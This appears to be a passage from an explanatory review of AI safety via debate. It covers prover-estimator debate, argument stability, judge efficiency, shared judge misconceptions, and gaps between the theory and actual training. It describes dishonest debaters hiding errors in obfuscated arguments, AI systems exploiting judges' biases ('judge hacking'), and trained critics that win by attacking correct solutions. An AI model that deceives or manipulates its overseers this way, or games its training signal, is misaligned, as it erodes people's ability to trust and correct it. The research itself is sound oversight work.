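2. Bob reads all of it and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier steps it relies on.
4. Alice wins if the step holds or Bob accepted the argument. Otherwise Bob wins.

In the 100-step example, Bob now reads all 100 steps instead of five. Each step is simple by design, so he can find the false one in about the time it took Alice to write the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side always wins this game with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the argument is.

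People often disagree about individual steps, so a second version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear flaws. She drops one and predicts that 75% of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob challenges this, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The proof guarantees the honest side only a 60% win rate in this version, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises it.

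This version also requires that small errors don't add up. Suppose that when people's answers shift by one percentage point, the chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed then grows with K². Debate saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, so for an argument of 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100.

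The proof assumes that Alice can write out an argument that a person could check from start to finish. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains why this may be impossible even when a model's own reasoning is short. A model may take one step where a person would need a great many, so the human-checkable version can become too long to produce. For a transit plan, Alice would have to spell out and justify every assumption behind every forecast. The theorem also assumes that both debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge each step.

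### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that explore only part of an argument. They changed what the honest opponent has to do. Bob, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the error. He only has to say how likely each claim is, and Alice, the prover, has to show where he is wrong:

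1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability of "yes." A random draw with that probability gives yes or no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The program works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the original claim. If this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses. If it differs in the other direction, he gains.
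5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

The 100-step argument shows why this helps, if one ignores for a moment that Alice may split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right and adds that exactly one is wrong, so the conclusion is false. Alice picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is right, and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case she loses 0.99:

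0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice can't gain an advantage unless she knows something about where the error is. If neither debater knows where it is, Bob is protected, whereas in the original game this helped the liar.

The theorem shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive average reward against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. It also shows that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average reward to roughly this guaranteed reward multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

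#### What stability rules out

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number, ideally small.

Suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. The conclusion fails only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. If 15 chosen at random are wrong, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step argument, if one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

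But a correct 100-step proof has the same structure and is just as unstable. Bob can raise the same doubts about it, and an honest Alice may lose. The protocol rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because an honest Bob can still beat a false argument when stability doesn't hold. They suggest that future protocols could send mathematical claims to a proof-checking program such as Lean and use debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A transit plan would have both stable and fragile parts. A ridership forecast drawn from several surveys could survive an error in one of them, but a plan with a single river crossing fails if the tunnel can't be built.

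#### How practical the guarantee is

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With ten subclaims per split and five levels, an opponent who picks subclaims at random would need around 100,000 (10⁵) debates to catch one hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs about 1,000 (4⁵) debates to produce a useful training signal.

However, the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Stability therefore helps most when there are many subclaims, which is also when the guarantee about Bob's computing power is weakest. Since this is an upper bound, a real Bob might need far less.

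The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It builds him step by step from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined as authors. The corrected paper dates from July 2026.

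### How little the judge needs to read

If debates are to train models, the judge's time matters as much as the debaters' computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate a judge has to look at, where a bit is a single yes-or-no item. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For a computation with s operations, this takes at most

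log₂(s) + 3

bits. A million operations require 23, since 20 bits are enough to pick out one item in a million. A computation a trillion times longer requires only 63. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The researchers also proved that a judge can't do substantially better, because a debate about a question that depends on every bit of its input needs at least about that many.

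The result is less practical than it sounds. Most of the bits only locate the disputed step, and the judge then only has to check one elementary operation. Deciding whether a survey's sample was fair takes much more work, even if the answer is a single yes or no. More importantly, this theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake and obfuscated arguments can't arise. The researchers list realistic debaters and tests with language models as open problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the search for protocols that need few human judgments.

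### Judges who share a mistake

All these theorems assume the judge is right about the small questions at the end. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it treats the overall pattern of their answers as the standard of truth. If most people share a misconception about a step, the protocol reproduces it. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when people misjudge some of the questions.

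A majority vote can correct individual errors, but it can also amplify a shared misconception. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Irving and Askell made the same point in 2019, and it fits their idea of a threshold below which debate makes judgments worse.

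Judges in language-model experiments often make one kind of error more than the other. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. A debater trained against such a judge has a consistent weakness to exploit. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems could learn to exploit human judges' prior beliefs and biases, a danger they call judge hacking, following Voudouris and colleagues (2026). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests for such weaknesses by adding rhetorical tactics to debates with known answers and checking whether they give one side an advantage.

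### Whether the theory describes real training

Most experiments with language models have used short, free-form debates instead of the games in these theorems. Many of their tasks don't meet Irving and Askell's condition that the full argument be too long to fit in the debate. If a critic can read the entire solution, a dishonest solver has few places to hide an error, so good results on such tasks provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. A direct test would need a problem whose answer the experimenters know but whose full justification neither debater can check.

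Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend three changes for experiments: one debater should propose and the other evaluate, the evaluator should state probabilities, and the evaluator should get several training updates for each one the proposer gets. DeepMind's 2026 training runs followed the first recommendation. But their critic wrote criticisms instead of giving probabilities, and the two roles got about equal amounts of training.

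Skeptics can object that these theorems all describe how the best players would behave, while training may produce something else, as it did with Guan and Hou's small models. If training never reaches the equilibrium, a guarantee about it offers little protection.

A developer who wanted to rely on debate when deciding whether to release a system would need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. It starts from a claim about safety, breaks it into supporting claims, and answers possible objections to each. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the whole argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, but judged it "not strong with current techniques." A theorem about prover-estimator debate could support only one part of it. Experiments would have to establish that training came close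 to the equilibrium, that the questions in use have stable arguments, that people judge the final claims correctly, and that the model stays honest once training ends. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI alignment safety cases more generally because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas in established safety-critical industries the safety case guides decisions throughout the system's life.

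The theory has still been useful for finding out what goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano traced a serious failure in debates between people to the assumption of unlimited computing power, which had looked like a harmless simplification in 2018. The newer protocols also suggest a remedy for the critics that learned to attack correct solutions in recent training runs. Those critics could win by making the judge doubt the whole solution. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic has to name one step and the judge rules on that step alone, so a vague or false objection is much less likely to succeed. Researchers can try that rule without believing that training will reach the equilibrium in the proof.
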